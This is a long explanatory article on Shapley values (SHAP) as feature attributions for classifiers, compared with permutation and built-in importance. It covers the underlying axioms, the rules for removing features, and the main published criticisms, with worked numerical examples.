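# Shapley values as explanations of black-box classifiers, compared with permutation and built-in feature importance

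## Classifiers, Shapley values and two other ways to rank features

A classifier takes measurements of a case, called features, and returns a score for each possible class, such as the probability that a loan applicant will default or that a tumour is malignant. Feature importance methods score how much each feature matters to the classifier. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the classifier's output among the features. Permutation importance is the drop in accuracy, or in another performance measure, when an analyst shuffles one feature's values. Built-in importance is a score that comes from the model's own structure, such as the size of a coefficient. *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) names these as the three common methods, with scores from decision trees as the built-in kind. The three methods may rank the same classifier's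 features differently or similarly, and it is not obvious what to conclude in either case.

The Shapley value is the oldest of the three. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 to calculate what a player can expect to gain from a cooperative game, in which players earn something by working together. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Built-in importance scores for trees go back at least to a 1984 book that Breiman co-wrote. Breiman (2001) introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* for models of that name, which are large collections of decision trees that vote on the class. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used the Shapley value to explain single predictions of any classifier,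 with a sampling method to keep the computation manageable. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which showed that six existing explanation methods, three of which already used Shapley's equations, share one additive form.

### Classifiers and black boxes

Štrumbelj and Kononenko define a classifier as a function *f* that takes a point in the feature space (the set of all possible combinations of feature values) and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each class. In a probabilistic classifier, these numbers add up to 1. A traditional classifier gives 1 to a single class and 0 to the rest. Explaining a prediction means studying the number that *f* returns for one chosen class, usually the one with the highest score.

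*Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) uses "black box" to mean a model, such as a neural network or a support vector machine, that provides no direct explanation for its predictions. Secrecy, like complexity, can make a model a black box. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) examines COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect how COMPAS works.

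The choice of method depends on how much access the analyst has to the classifier. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) separates model-specific techniques, which require a model's internals, from model-agnostic ones, which work on any model. A model-agnostic method uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, but the analyst must still be able to run the classifier on altered inputs. Fisher and colleagues had only the published COMPAS scores, so they fitted other models to those scores as stand-ins. Where such access exists, Štrumbelj and Kononenko favor model-agnostic methods for a practical reason. A user who replaces one type of model with a better one can keep the same explanation method and compare how the two models treat the same case.

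Explanations also differ in scope. A local attribution gives each feature a score for its part in one prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko start with the example of a woman travelling third class on the Titanic. A simple probabilistic model gave her a 67% chance of survival, against a base rate of 32%. Being female raised her predicted chance, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly. Global importance gives each feature one score for a whole dataset. A customer who wants to know why a bank refused her credit needs a local attribution, while an engineer who wants to check which features a model uses needs global importance. Permutation and built-in importance, in their usual forms, are global. Shapley values for a prediction are local, so they have to be converted into global scores before the rankings can be compared.

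### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set *N* of *n* players and a function *v* that assigns a number to every subset of the players, called a coalition. The number is what those players can earn without the others. The empty coalition earns nothing. All the players together earn *v*(*N*), and they need a rule for dividing it.

A player's Shapley value is the amount they add to the group's earnings when players join one at a time, averaged over all possible joining orders. Suppose player 1 earns 10 alone, player 2 earns 20 alone, and together they earn 50. If player 1 joins first, she adds 10 and player 2 then adds 40. If player 2 joins first, he adds 20 and player 1 then adds 30. Player 1's Shapley value is therefore (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and player 2's is (40 + 20)/2 = 30, which sum to the 50 they earn together.

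For *n* players the Shapley value of player *i* is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every coalition *S* that lacks player *i*, and the last bracket is what *i* adds to *S*. The fraction is the share of all *n*! orders of the players in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. Those members can arrive in |*S*|! orders, and the players after *i* can arrive in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders.

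Acharya and de Raaij (2026), in *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, explain why Shapley's rule does not give every coalition the same weight. In a random order, player *i* is equally likely to find 0, 1, 2 or any other number of players already there. If coalitions were drawn with equal weight, nearly all would contain about half the players, so very small and very large ones would hardly count. In one of their examples, three parties in a parliament hold 2, 1 and 1 seats, and a bill requires 2.5 votes. The large party can pass it with either small one, and the small parties cannot pass it without the large one. The large party's arrival turns defeat into victory in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, and each small party gets 1/6. Equal weights for coalitions would give 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25, more than the total of 1 to be divided.

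The usual argument for Shapley's rule is that it alone satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' payoffs add up to *v*(*N*).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same payoff.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games, their payoffs in the combined game are the sums of their payoffs in the separate games.

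Other authors count the axioms differently. Shapley himself used three, according to *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, because his efficiency axiom also covered players who add nothing.

The two-player game shows how the axioms determine the answer. It is the sum of three smaller games: the first pays 10 whenever player 1 is present, the second pays 20 whenever player 2 is present, and the third pays a bonus of 20 only when both are. In the first game, player 2 is a dummy and gets nothing, so by efficiency player 1 gets all 10. By the same reasoning, player 2 gets all 20 in the second. The bonus depends on both players alike, so symmetry gives each of them 10. Additivity then gives player 1 10 + 10 = 20 and player 2 20 + 10 = 30, as before. This derivation relies heavily on additivity, which Acharya and de Raaij find harder to argue for than the other axioms because they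 can imagine a reasonable rule without it.

To explain a prediction, the analyst treats the features as the players. The value function *v* gives each set of features the change in the classifier's score from a baseline when only those features have their actual values and stand-ins replace the rest. There are several ways to choose the stand-ins, and they lead to different games. By efficiency, the local attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. For the Titanic passenger, with the base rate as the baseline, they would have to total 35 percentage points.

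The usual global score built from these attributions is mean absolute SHAP, which is the average absolute value of a feature's local attributions over the dataset. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) uses this score. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling. A feature that raises the classifier's score by 0.3 for half the cases and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half has a plain average of zero but a mean absolute SHAP of 0.3. *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* instead reads importance from the range of a feature's SHAP values, which can be wide because of two unusual cases.

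This calculation does not use the true classes of the cases. Ewald and colleagues note that global scores made from SHAP values depend only on the prediction function. A feature can therefore score high because it moves the predictions a lot, even if it moves them away from the true classes. Some authors would not call this importance. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* reserves the term for a feature's contribution to predictive performance, which can be measured only with the true classes.

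### Permutation importance

Permutation importance does measure performance. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the documentation for a Python machine-learning library, gives the procedure for a model that is already fitted. Compute the model's score *s* on a dataset. Shuffle one column, so that each row receives some other row's value for that feature, and compute the score again. Do this *K* times. The importance of feature *j* is

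$$i_j=s-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,j}$$

where *s*<sub>*k*,*j*</sub> is the score after the *k*-th shuffle of column *j*. The model stays as it was throughout. Shuffling keeps the feature's own distribution intact but breaks its connection with the true class, and also with the other features.

The analyst has three decisions to make, one of which is the choice of performance measure. The worked example in the scikit-learn guide is a regression, but the method is the same for classifiers. The model predicts the progression of diabetes and reaches an R² (the share of variance it accounts for) of 0.356 on held-out data. Shuffling a feature labelled s5 lowers R² by 0.204, and shuffling body mass index lowers it by 0.176. Four features have an importance more than two standard deviations above zero when the measure is R² or mean squared error. With mean absolute percentage error, only three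 do, though the top features stay in the same order. According to the guide, the choice of measure can be critical for classifiers trained on very unequal classes. This is plausible because, if 95% of cases belong to one class, a classifier can lose most of its ability to identify the other 5% while its accuracy barely changes.

The result also depends on which data is used. On held-out data, it shows which features help the model generalise. On training data, features also appear important if the model has overfitted to them, meaning that it has learned chance patterns in the training sample.

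Each shuffle is random, so repeating it gives a steadier average and an idea of the spread. The diabetes example uses 30 shuffles. The default in Debian's copy of the scikit-learn code is 5, which seems few for ranking two features with nearly equal scores.

Breiman's original version of permutation importance was designed for random forests. Each tree in a forest grows from a random sample of the training rows, and the remaining rows, the tree's "out-of-bag" data, serve as a test set. Breiman shuffled a feature in the out-of-bag rows, combined the trees' predictions by majority vote, and reported the percentage rise in the misclassification rate. In one example, he classified 435 members of the US Congress as Republicans or Democrats from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error. A forest that used that issue alone had a test error of 4.3%, about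 the same as with all 16.

Fisher and colleagues extended the idea to any prediction model and called it "model reliance". They divide the expected loss with the feature scrambled by the expected loss without scrambling, whereas scikit-learn takes the difference. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that it leaves the loss unchanged. For one model, one dataset and one loss function, the ratio, the difference and Breiman's percentage all rank the features in the same order, because the unscrambled loss is the same for every feature. The three measures are not interchangeable when comparing scores across models.

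All of these scores describe a particular model. The scikit-learn guide notes that a feature of low importance to a bad model may be very important to a good one, and recommends checking the model's performance on held-out data before computing any importances.

### Built-in importance

The best-known built-in scores come from decision trees. A tree splits its training rows repeatedly, each time by the value of one feature, to get groups in which one class predominates. Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, measures how mixed a group is. For two classes, it ranges from 0 in a pure group to 0.5 in an even mixture. Suppose a split divides 100 evenly mixed rows into two groups of 50, one with 40 positives and 10 negatives and the other the reverse. Each new group has an impurity of 0.32, so the split reduces impurity by 0.18. A feature's impurity importance is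 the sum of these reductions over all the splits that use it, weighted by the number of rows at each split and, in a forest, averaged over the trees. Because the reductions are normally measured on the training rows, a feature that is useless on new data can score high in an overfitted model.

Gain is a similar quantity for boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. It is the improvement in the training objective from a split. Split count, a cruder measure, is the number of times the trees use the feature. Libraries use these terms differently. *Feature importance*, a documentation page for the widely used boosting library XGBoost, defines "gain" as a feature's share of the total gain. In ELI5, a Python package that reports importances for the same models, "gain" is the average gain per split and "weight" is the split count, although XGBoost's page uses "weight"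 for the coefficient in a linear model. Total and average gain can rank features in opposite orders. If feature A has one split with a gain of 40 and feature B has ten splits with a gain of 5 each, B ranks higher on total gain (50 to 40) and on split count, but A ranks higher on average gain (40 to 5).

For linear models, the built-in score is the absolute value of the feature's coefficient. According to XGBoost's documentation, this ranking is meaningful only if the features are on the same scale. For example, measuring height in centimetres instead of metres divides its coefficient by 100 but leaves every prediction unchanged.

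Built-in importance, a score that the model itself supplies, is also called "natural importance". *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) uses "natural" in a nearly opposite sense, for scenarios in which the model is only a tool for studying a phenomenon in the world. For example, a scientist might want to know which genes are related to a disease. If two genes carry the same information, an accurate model may use only one of them. An engineer studying the model needs to know about that one gene, but the scientist needs to know about both. Catav and colleagues argue that Shapley values can mislead the scientist, partly because copies of a feature dilute its score. The later version, *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Fu and colleagues, 2021), instead uses the phrase "explaining the data". It classes coefficients and summed gains among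 the scores that explain a model, so they are not "natural" in the 2020 sense.

### Comparing two rankings

Mean absolute SHAP is in the units of the classifier's output, permutation importance is in the units of a performance measure, and a split count has no units, so comparisons mostly use the order of the features. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of scores. For *n* features without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Kendall's correlation is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both lists, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Both correlations range from −1 for reversed lists to 1 for identical ones. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the first *k* features that the two lists have in common, regardless of order.

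Measures of agreement between rankings can differ even for short lists. If one method ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, D, E, Spearman's correlation is 0.9, Kendall's is 0.8, top-2 overlap is complete and top-1 overlap is zero. If the methods had disagreed about the order of D and E instead, both correlations would be the same, but the methods would have agreed on the most important feature. Catav and colleagues deal with this by applying a Kendall distance (0 for perfect agreement) only to the top of the lists, at several lengths from 3 to 50.

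Ewald and colleagues use a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features in real data. They compare permutation importance with the rise in error after refitting the model without each feature. The two lists of the six most important features share temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data, but in a different order.

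## How Shapley values are defined for a classifier, and what the axioms guarantee

To apply Shapley's formula to a classifier, the analyst has to define a value function. This means choosing which of the classifier's outputs to explain and what to substitute for the features missing from a coalition. Two analysts who choose differently can get different Shapley values for the same feature, case and classifier, and both sets of values will satisfy the axioms.

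### Which output to explain

Many classifiers produce several outputs. Logistic regression, for example, adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of a class, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the class. It then converts the log-odds to *p* and assigns the class if *p* is above a threshold. An analyst can explain the log-odds, the probability or the final label.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared the three on models with two independent, normally distributed features. In one of their set-ups the log-odds are simply *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, both features have a mean of 0, and their standard deviations are 2 and 1. For a case with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1.1, the Shapley values come out as follows:

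| Output explained | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Probability | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Label (threshold 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Feature 2 is more important on the log-odds scale, and feature 1 on the other two. On the log-odds scale, a feature's Shapley value depends only on its coefficient and its distance from its mean. On the other scales, the spread of the features also matters, and here it makes feature 1 more informative about the label. If we know only that *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1, a positive label is fairly certain, because feature 2 falls below −1 in just 16% of cases. It is less certain if we know only that *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1.1, because feature 1 falls below −1.1 in 29% of cases.

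In simulations of a million cases with these standard deviations, the most important feature differed between log-odds and probability in 3.5% of cases, and the sign of an attribution differed in 6.5%. Between log-odds and label, the figures were 7.0% and 21.6%. Differences were more common when one class was more likely than the other. Differences between log-odds and probability almost vanished when the log-odds varied very little, because the curve relating the two is nearly straight over a short range.

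The choice of output also affects global scores. When Kumar and Chandran added up the absolute Shapley values over all cases, feature 1 was 2 times as important as feature 2 for the log-odds, 2.19 times for the probability and 2.28 times for the label. The order stayed the same here, but shifts of this size could easily reorder some features in a model with dozens of similar importance. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output is in use, such as the label if a bank accepts or rejects applications, or the probability if it estimates a default rate.

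### Four ways to remove a feature

Most classifiers cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst needs a rule for handling the features outside the coalition. Here *x* is the case being explained, *S* is the coalition, *S̄* is the set of remaining features, and *u*(*S*) is the output that the rule produces when only the features in *S* are known. The value function is *v*(*S*) = *u*(*S*) − *u*(∅). Four rules for computing *u*(*S*) are common.

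The first is a fixed baseline, which gives the missing features their values in one reference case *x*′:

$$u(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

The Shapley values then explain why the classifier scored this case differently from the reference case. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests choosing the reference case to suit the person reading the explanation. If a rejected loan applicant is compared with someone of her own age, age gets a Shapley value of zero, and the explanation covers only things she might change. Often no reference case is the obvious choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the popular choice of all zeros can give odd results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If the reference case uses the average of each feature, height gets a Shapley value of zero for a person of average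 height.

Marginal removal averages over the data. If *X* is a random row of the dataset,

$$u(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The known features keep their values from *x*, and the missing ones take theirs from random rows, whether or not those rows resemble *x*. This shows how the classifier's output would change, on average, if someone set the known features by hand and left the others unchanged.

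Conditional removal averages only over rows that match *x* on the known features:

$$u(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

This is the output a person would expect if she knew only these facts about the case. Marginal and conditional removal give the same result when the features are independent. Many authors call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

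The last rule is retraining. The analyst trains a new classifier *f*<sub>*S*</sub> for every coalition, using only the features in it:

$$u(S)=f_S(x_S)$$

Retraining shows how the prediction depends on which features were available for learning. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it in earlier work and dropped it in their 2010 paper. Retraining requires the training data and the learning algorithm, so someone who can only query a finished classifier cannot use it. It also describes a whole family of classifiers instead of the one in use.

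These rules also have variants. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method draws missing values uniformly from all possible values, however rare they are in the data. Some marginal methods draw each missing feature from a different row, which breaks the links among the missing features as well as their links to the known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the effect with a model that multiplies two bits, *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, where the bits are always equal and each is 1 half the time. The average output is 0.5 if both bits come from the same row and 0.25 if they come from separate rows. For the input (1, 1), the model outputs 1, so the Shapley values sum to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

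### Two worked examples

Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate their method with the expression "1 OR 1". The classifier returns 1 if at least one of two bits is 1, and the input is (1, 1). Earlier explanation methods removed one feature at a time. Hiding either bit leaves the output at 1 because the other bit is still 1, so those methods gave both features a score of zero, wrongly implying that neither contributed to the result.

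The Shapley value also depends on the expected output when both features are hidden. Three of the four possible inputs give 1, so *u*(∅) = 3/4. Knowing either bit, or both, raises the expected output to 1, so every non-empty coalition is worth 1/4. Whichever feature arrives first adds 1/4, and the other adds nothing. Each feature is first in half of the orders, so it gets 1/8. With a fixed baseline of (0, 0), the first feature to arrive would raise the output from 0 to 1, and each feature would get 1/2.

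In the OR example the features are independent, so marginal and conditional removal agree. A copied feature separates them. Suppose that *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are identical fair bits, so the data contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers. The model returns *x*<sub>1</sub> and never reads *x*<sub>2</sub>. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

| Features known | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
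|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal removal, *x*<sub>1</sub> adds 0.5 in either order and *x*<sub>2</sub> adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. Under conditional removal, knowing *x*<sub>2</sub> reveals *x*<sub>1</sub>, so whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

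Retraining would also give 0.25 each if the true class equals *x*<sub>1</sub>, since a classifier trained on *x*<sub>2</sub> alone would predict perfectly. A baseline of (0, 0) would give 1 to *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0 to *x*<sub>2</sub>. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the same pair of bits with a model that adds them. Marginal removal then gives each feature 0.5 for the input (1, 1), because this model depends on both.

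### What the axioms apply to

A Shapley value of 0.25 for an unused feature does not break the dummy axiom, although it appears to. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who give the copied-feature example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain why. The axiom concerns the value function *v*, and under conditional removal *v* changes when *x*<sub>2</sub> joins the empty coalition, even though the model *f* ignores *x*<sub>2</sub>. The axioms hold for *v* under every removal rule, but most users care about *f*.

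Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many versions of the Shapley value make its uniqueness "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one explanation. Uniqueness means that only one attribution method satisfies the axioms for a given *v*, but it doesn't determine how to get *v* from *f*. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) contains a uniqueness theorem for models that explicitly assumes a fixed rule for removing features. Its axioms also include a form of symmetry. Lundberg and Lee had left symmetry out as redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi showed with a counterexample that it is not. For the product of three features, a method that always adds the features in the same order satisfies Lundberg and Lee's three conditions but gives nearly all the credit to the last feature.

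Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional removal violates linearity, a version of the additivity axiom, but this objection is weaker. In their example, one model squares *y*, another returns *x*, and a third adds the two results. The attributions fail to add up only because *y* is the only player in the first game and *x* is the only player in the second, while both are players in the third. If both features are players in all three games, *y* gets 11.25 in the first, 2 in the second and 13.25 in the third, as additivity requires. The example does show that conditional attributions depend on which features are players.

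### True to the model or true to the data

The main dispute is over whether a feature that the model never reads should get any credit.

Janzing and colleagues say no, for a causal reason. The inputs of a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the features in the outside world. To find out what an input does, one sets it to a value and leaves the others as they are. Averaging the results gives exactly the formula for marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP values by conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Some later researchers tried to approximate the conditional version more closely. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop these efforts, because they think the conditional definition is wrong and marginal removal is correct.

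Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection to conditional removal, which is that real datasets rarely contain many rows that match a case exactly. If every value in a case is unique, knowing any single feature narrows the data to that one row. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. They saw a milder version of this in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on records of 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional removal gave credit to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten attributions identical. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the results then depend on how near a match has to be. Sundararajan and Najmi favor a fixed baseline.

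Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think each rule suits a different purpose. Marginal removal gives attributions that are true to the model, which an applicant needs if she wants to know why a bank's model rejected her. Conditional removal gives attributions that are true to the data, which a biologist needs when looking for the genes behind a disease, as in Catav and colleagues' example.

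Chen and colleagues tested both cases. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub website. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their means, one at a time, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model with coefficients *β* and feature means *μ*, the marginal Shapley value of feature *i* is *β*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*i*</sub>), which is how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its mean. The experiment illustrates what marginal values measure, but it is not independent evidence that they are better.

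The second test is more informative. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a type of linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. When they ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, conditional removal recovered more of the 40 than marginal removal did. Results with marginal removal also improved when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features. A scientist can therefore spread credit across correlated features by changing either the model or the explanation.

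Credit for unused features can also be useful in audits. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional removal also gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input but is correlated with features that were. It could likewise reveal that a lender's model tracks a protected characteristic the lender had left out, whereas marginal removal would give that characteristic zero credit.

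Chen and colleagues seem right that the two rules answer different questions, but researchers have not settled on this view. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between them "a source of controversy". It also lists Sundararajan and Najmi as supporters of the conditional version, although they criticised it, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the label.

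### From local attributions to mean absolute SHAP

The gene ranking used mean absolute SHAP. For *m* cases, the score of feature *j* is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\bigl|\phi_j(x^{(r)})\bigr|$$

where *φ*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sup>(*r*)</sup>) is the feature's Shapley value in case *r*. The axioms hold for the attributions of each case. Most of them do not survive the averaging.

Efficiency is lost because taking absolute values removes the signs. In the earlier example of two identical bits, a classifier with the score 0.5 + 0.4(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) gives 0.5 for every case in the data. Under marginal removal, the attributions are 0.2 and −0.2 for (1, 1), and the reverse for (0, 0). They add up to zero in both cases, as efficiency requires. But mean absolute SHAP is 0.2 for both features, so both look influential even though the classifier gives every real case the same score.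 Conditional removal gives both features zero.

Additivity fails for a similar reason. If a feature raises the score in one model and lowers it by the same amount in another, it can have a high mean absolute SHAP in both models and zero in the model that averages their scores. An ensemble's global importances are therefore not the averages of its members' importances.

Despite the symmetry axiom, two features that a model treats identically can get different Shapley values. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to a patient's score for each of two independent symptoms, one of which occurs in half of patients and the other in a tenth. In a patient who has both, the common symptom gets 0.15 and the rare one 0.27. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because a value further from its average does more to explain why the case is unusual. The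 order reverses over the whole dataset. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.15 for the common symptom and 0.054 for the rare one, so a feature that matters a great deal to a few people can rank low.

The dummy property still holds after averaging, in that a feature with a Shapley value of zero in every case also has a mean of zero.

The axioms do not establish the mean absolute value as the right way to summarize attributions across cases. Suppose feature A has an attribution of 0.1 in every case, while feature B has 0.5 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest. A ranks higher by mean absolute value (0.1 versus 0.05), but B ranks higher by root mean square (0.16 versus 0.1) and by maximum. Methods such as SAGE avoid choosing a summary by applying Shapley's rule to predictive performance instead of to single predictions.

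### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional removal is satisfactory, and that Shapley values would have problems even if one of them were. (The first author is Elizabeth Kumar, a different Kumar from the one who compared log-odds and probabilities.)

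They object to conditional removal because redundant features change the other features' Shapley values. The two players from the earlier example, who earn 10 and 20 alone and 50 together, have Shapley values of 20 and 30. Now add player 3, an exact copy of player 2 who contributes nothing once player 2 is present. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, player 1 gets 10/3 + 2 × 30/3 = 23.3 and players 2 and 3 get 13.3 each, which moves player 1 from last place to first. For a classifier, adding a duplicate column to the features being explained can likewise reverse a ranking, even though every prediction on real data stays the same. An auditor who counts a protected characteristic and its proxy as two features will get different numbers from one who counts them as one.

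Kumar and colleagues object to marginal removal because it creates impossible cases. Suppose a dataset contains *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and their product *x*<sub>3</sub>. If the analyst keeps the first two and draws the third from another row, it will almost never equal their product. Such rows never appeared in the training data, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, but it still counts towards the explanation. Relying on these unrealistic inputs also makes the explanations open to manipulation. Kumar and colleagues cite work that criticises permutation importance on the same grounds.

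A third objection applies even when the features are independent. Additivity suits models that add up the effects of their features, but many models do not. For example, a model might multiply *d* independent features, each with a mean of zero. If any feature is missing, the expected product is zero, so only the full coalition can have a nonzero value. Every feature then gets an equal share, *f*(*x*)/*d*, whatever its value. With inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1, each gets a third of the output. This is defensible as a division of credit, because the product depends on all its factors, but it is useless for ranking features, because mean absolute SHAP is the same for all of them even if some vary far more than others.

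Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values give people what they want from an explanation. They give the example of a model with a single feature and a score of 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with *x* = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so the Shapley value of *x* is 2. She might conclude from this large positive value and her above-average *x* that a higher *x* would raise her score, but any change would lower it. They also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output and trusted it too much, and another that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct.

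Chen and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply. They accept that there are two rules but deny that this is a critical flaw, arguing that each is meaningful in the right context. This addresses the charge of ambiguity better than it addresses the other objections, because it gives an analyst no way to decide which duplicates to count as players or what to do about products.

Other researchers have tried to settle such questions with causal knowledge. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, drop the symmetry axiom and consider only the orders in which causes are added before their effects. A feature that merely copies its cause then receives zero attribution. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes the indirect effects that marginal removal leaves out. If one feature causes another, setting the first also changes the expected value of the second. Kumar and colleagues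 consider the dependence on causal knowledge a significant limitation, since the attributions change with the analyst's beliefs about the causes.

### Credit for logically irrelevant features

Another criticism is that a feature can have the largest Shapley value even if it is logically irrelevant to the prediction, as Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the case being explained guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

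One of their classifiers has four binary features. It returns 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the first three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), it predicts 0. Fixing the first three features at 1 guarantees this prediction whatever the value of feature 4. No other minimal set of features guarantees it, so features 1, 2 and 3 are relevant and feature 4 is irrelevant.

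To find the Shapley value of feature 4, treat all 16 inputs as equally likely. The probability that the classifier returns 1 depends on how many of the first three features are known to be 1:

| Known among features 1–3 | Feature 4 unknown | Feature 4 known | Feature 4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, feature 4 is equally likely to come after 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the others, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four values must add up to 0 − 3/16, so by symmetry each of the first three features gets about −0.12. The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest value in absolute size. Since the features are independent here, switching between marginal and conditional removal would not change this.

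*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already shown that irrelevant features can get credit while relevant ones get none, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature ranks first. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that classifiers like the one above exist for any number of features from four up. For five features, one of their lower bounds guarantees only 15 classifiers in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, out of more than four billion possible classifiers. They describe their bounds as fairly loose, so the true number may be much higher.

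One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Feature 4 has a positive Shapley value because learning that it is 1 doubles the chance that the prediction is 1 when nothing else is known. It raises the score, and the other three features lower it by more. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, reject this reply, arguing that a feature that is never needed to keep or change the prediction should count as unimportant. They prove that the smallest changes that flip a prediction never involve an irrelevant feature. In the example, changing any one of the first three features changes the prediction to 1, and changing feature 4 does nothing. They also extend the results to classifiers with more than two classes and to features with more than two values.

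Huang and Marques-Silva have the stronger argument if the user wants to know what would change the decision, but the Shapley values are correct if she wants to know how each feature value moves the expected score away from its average. The conflict is about single predictions. Over all 16 inputs, this classifier's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.19 for feature 4 and 0.09 for each of the others. That ranking is reasonable, because the classifier returns 1 only when feature 4 is 1, and no other single feature is always required.

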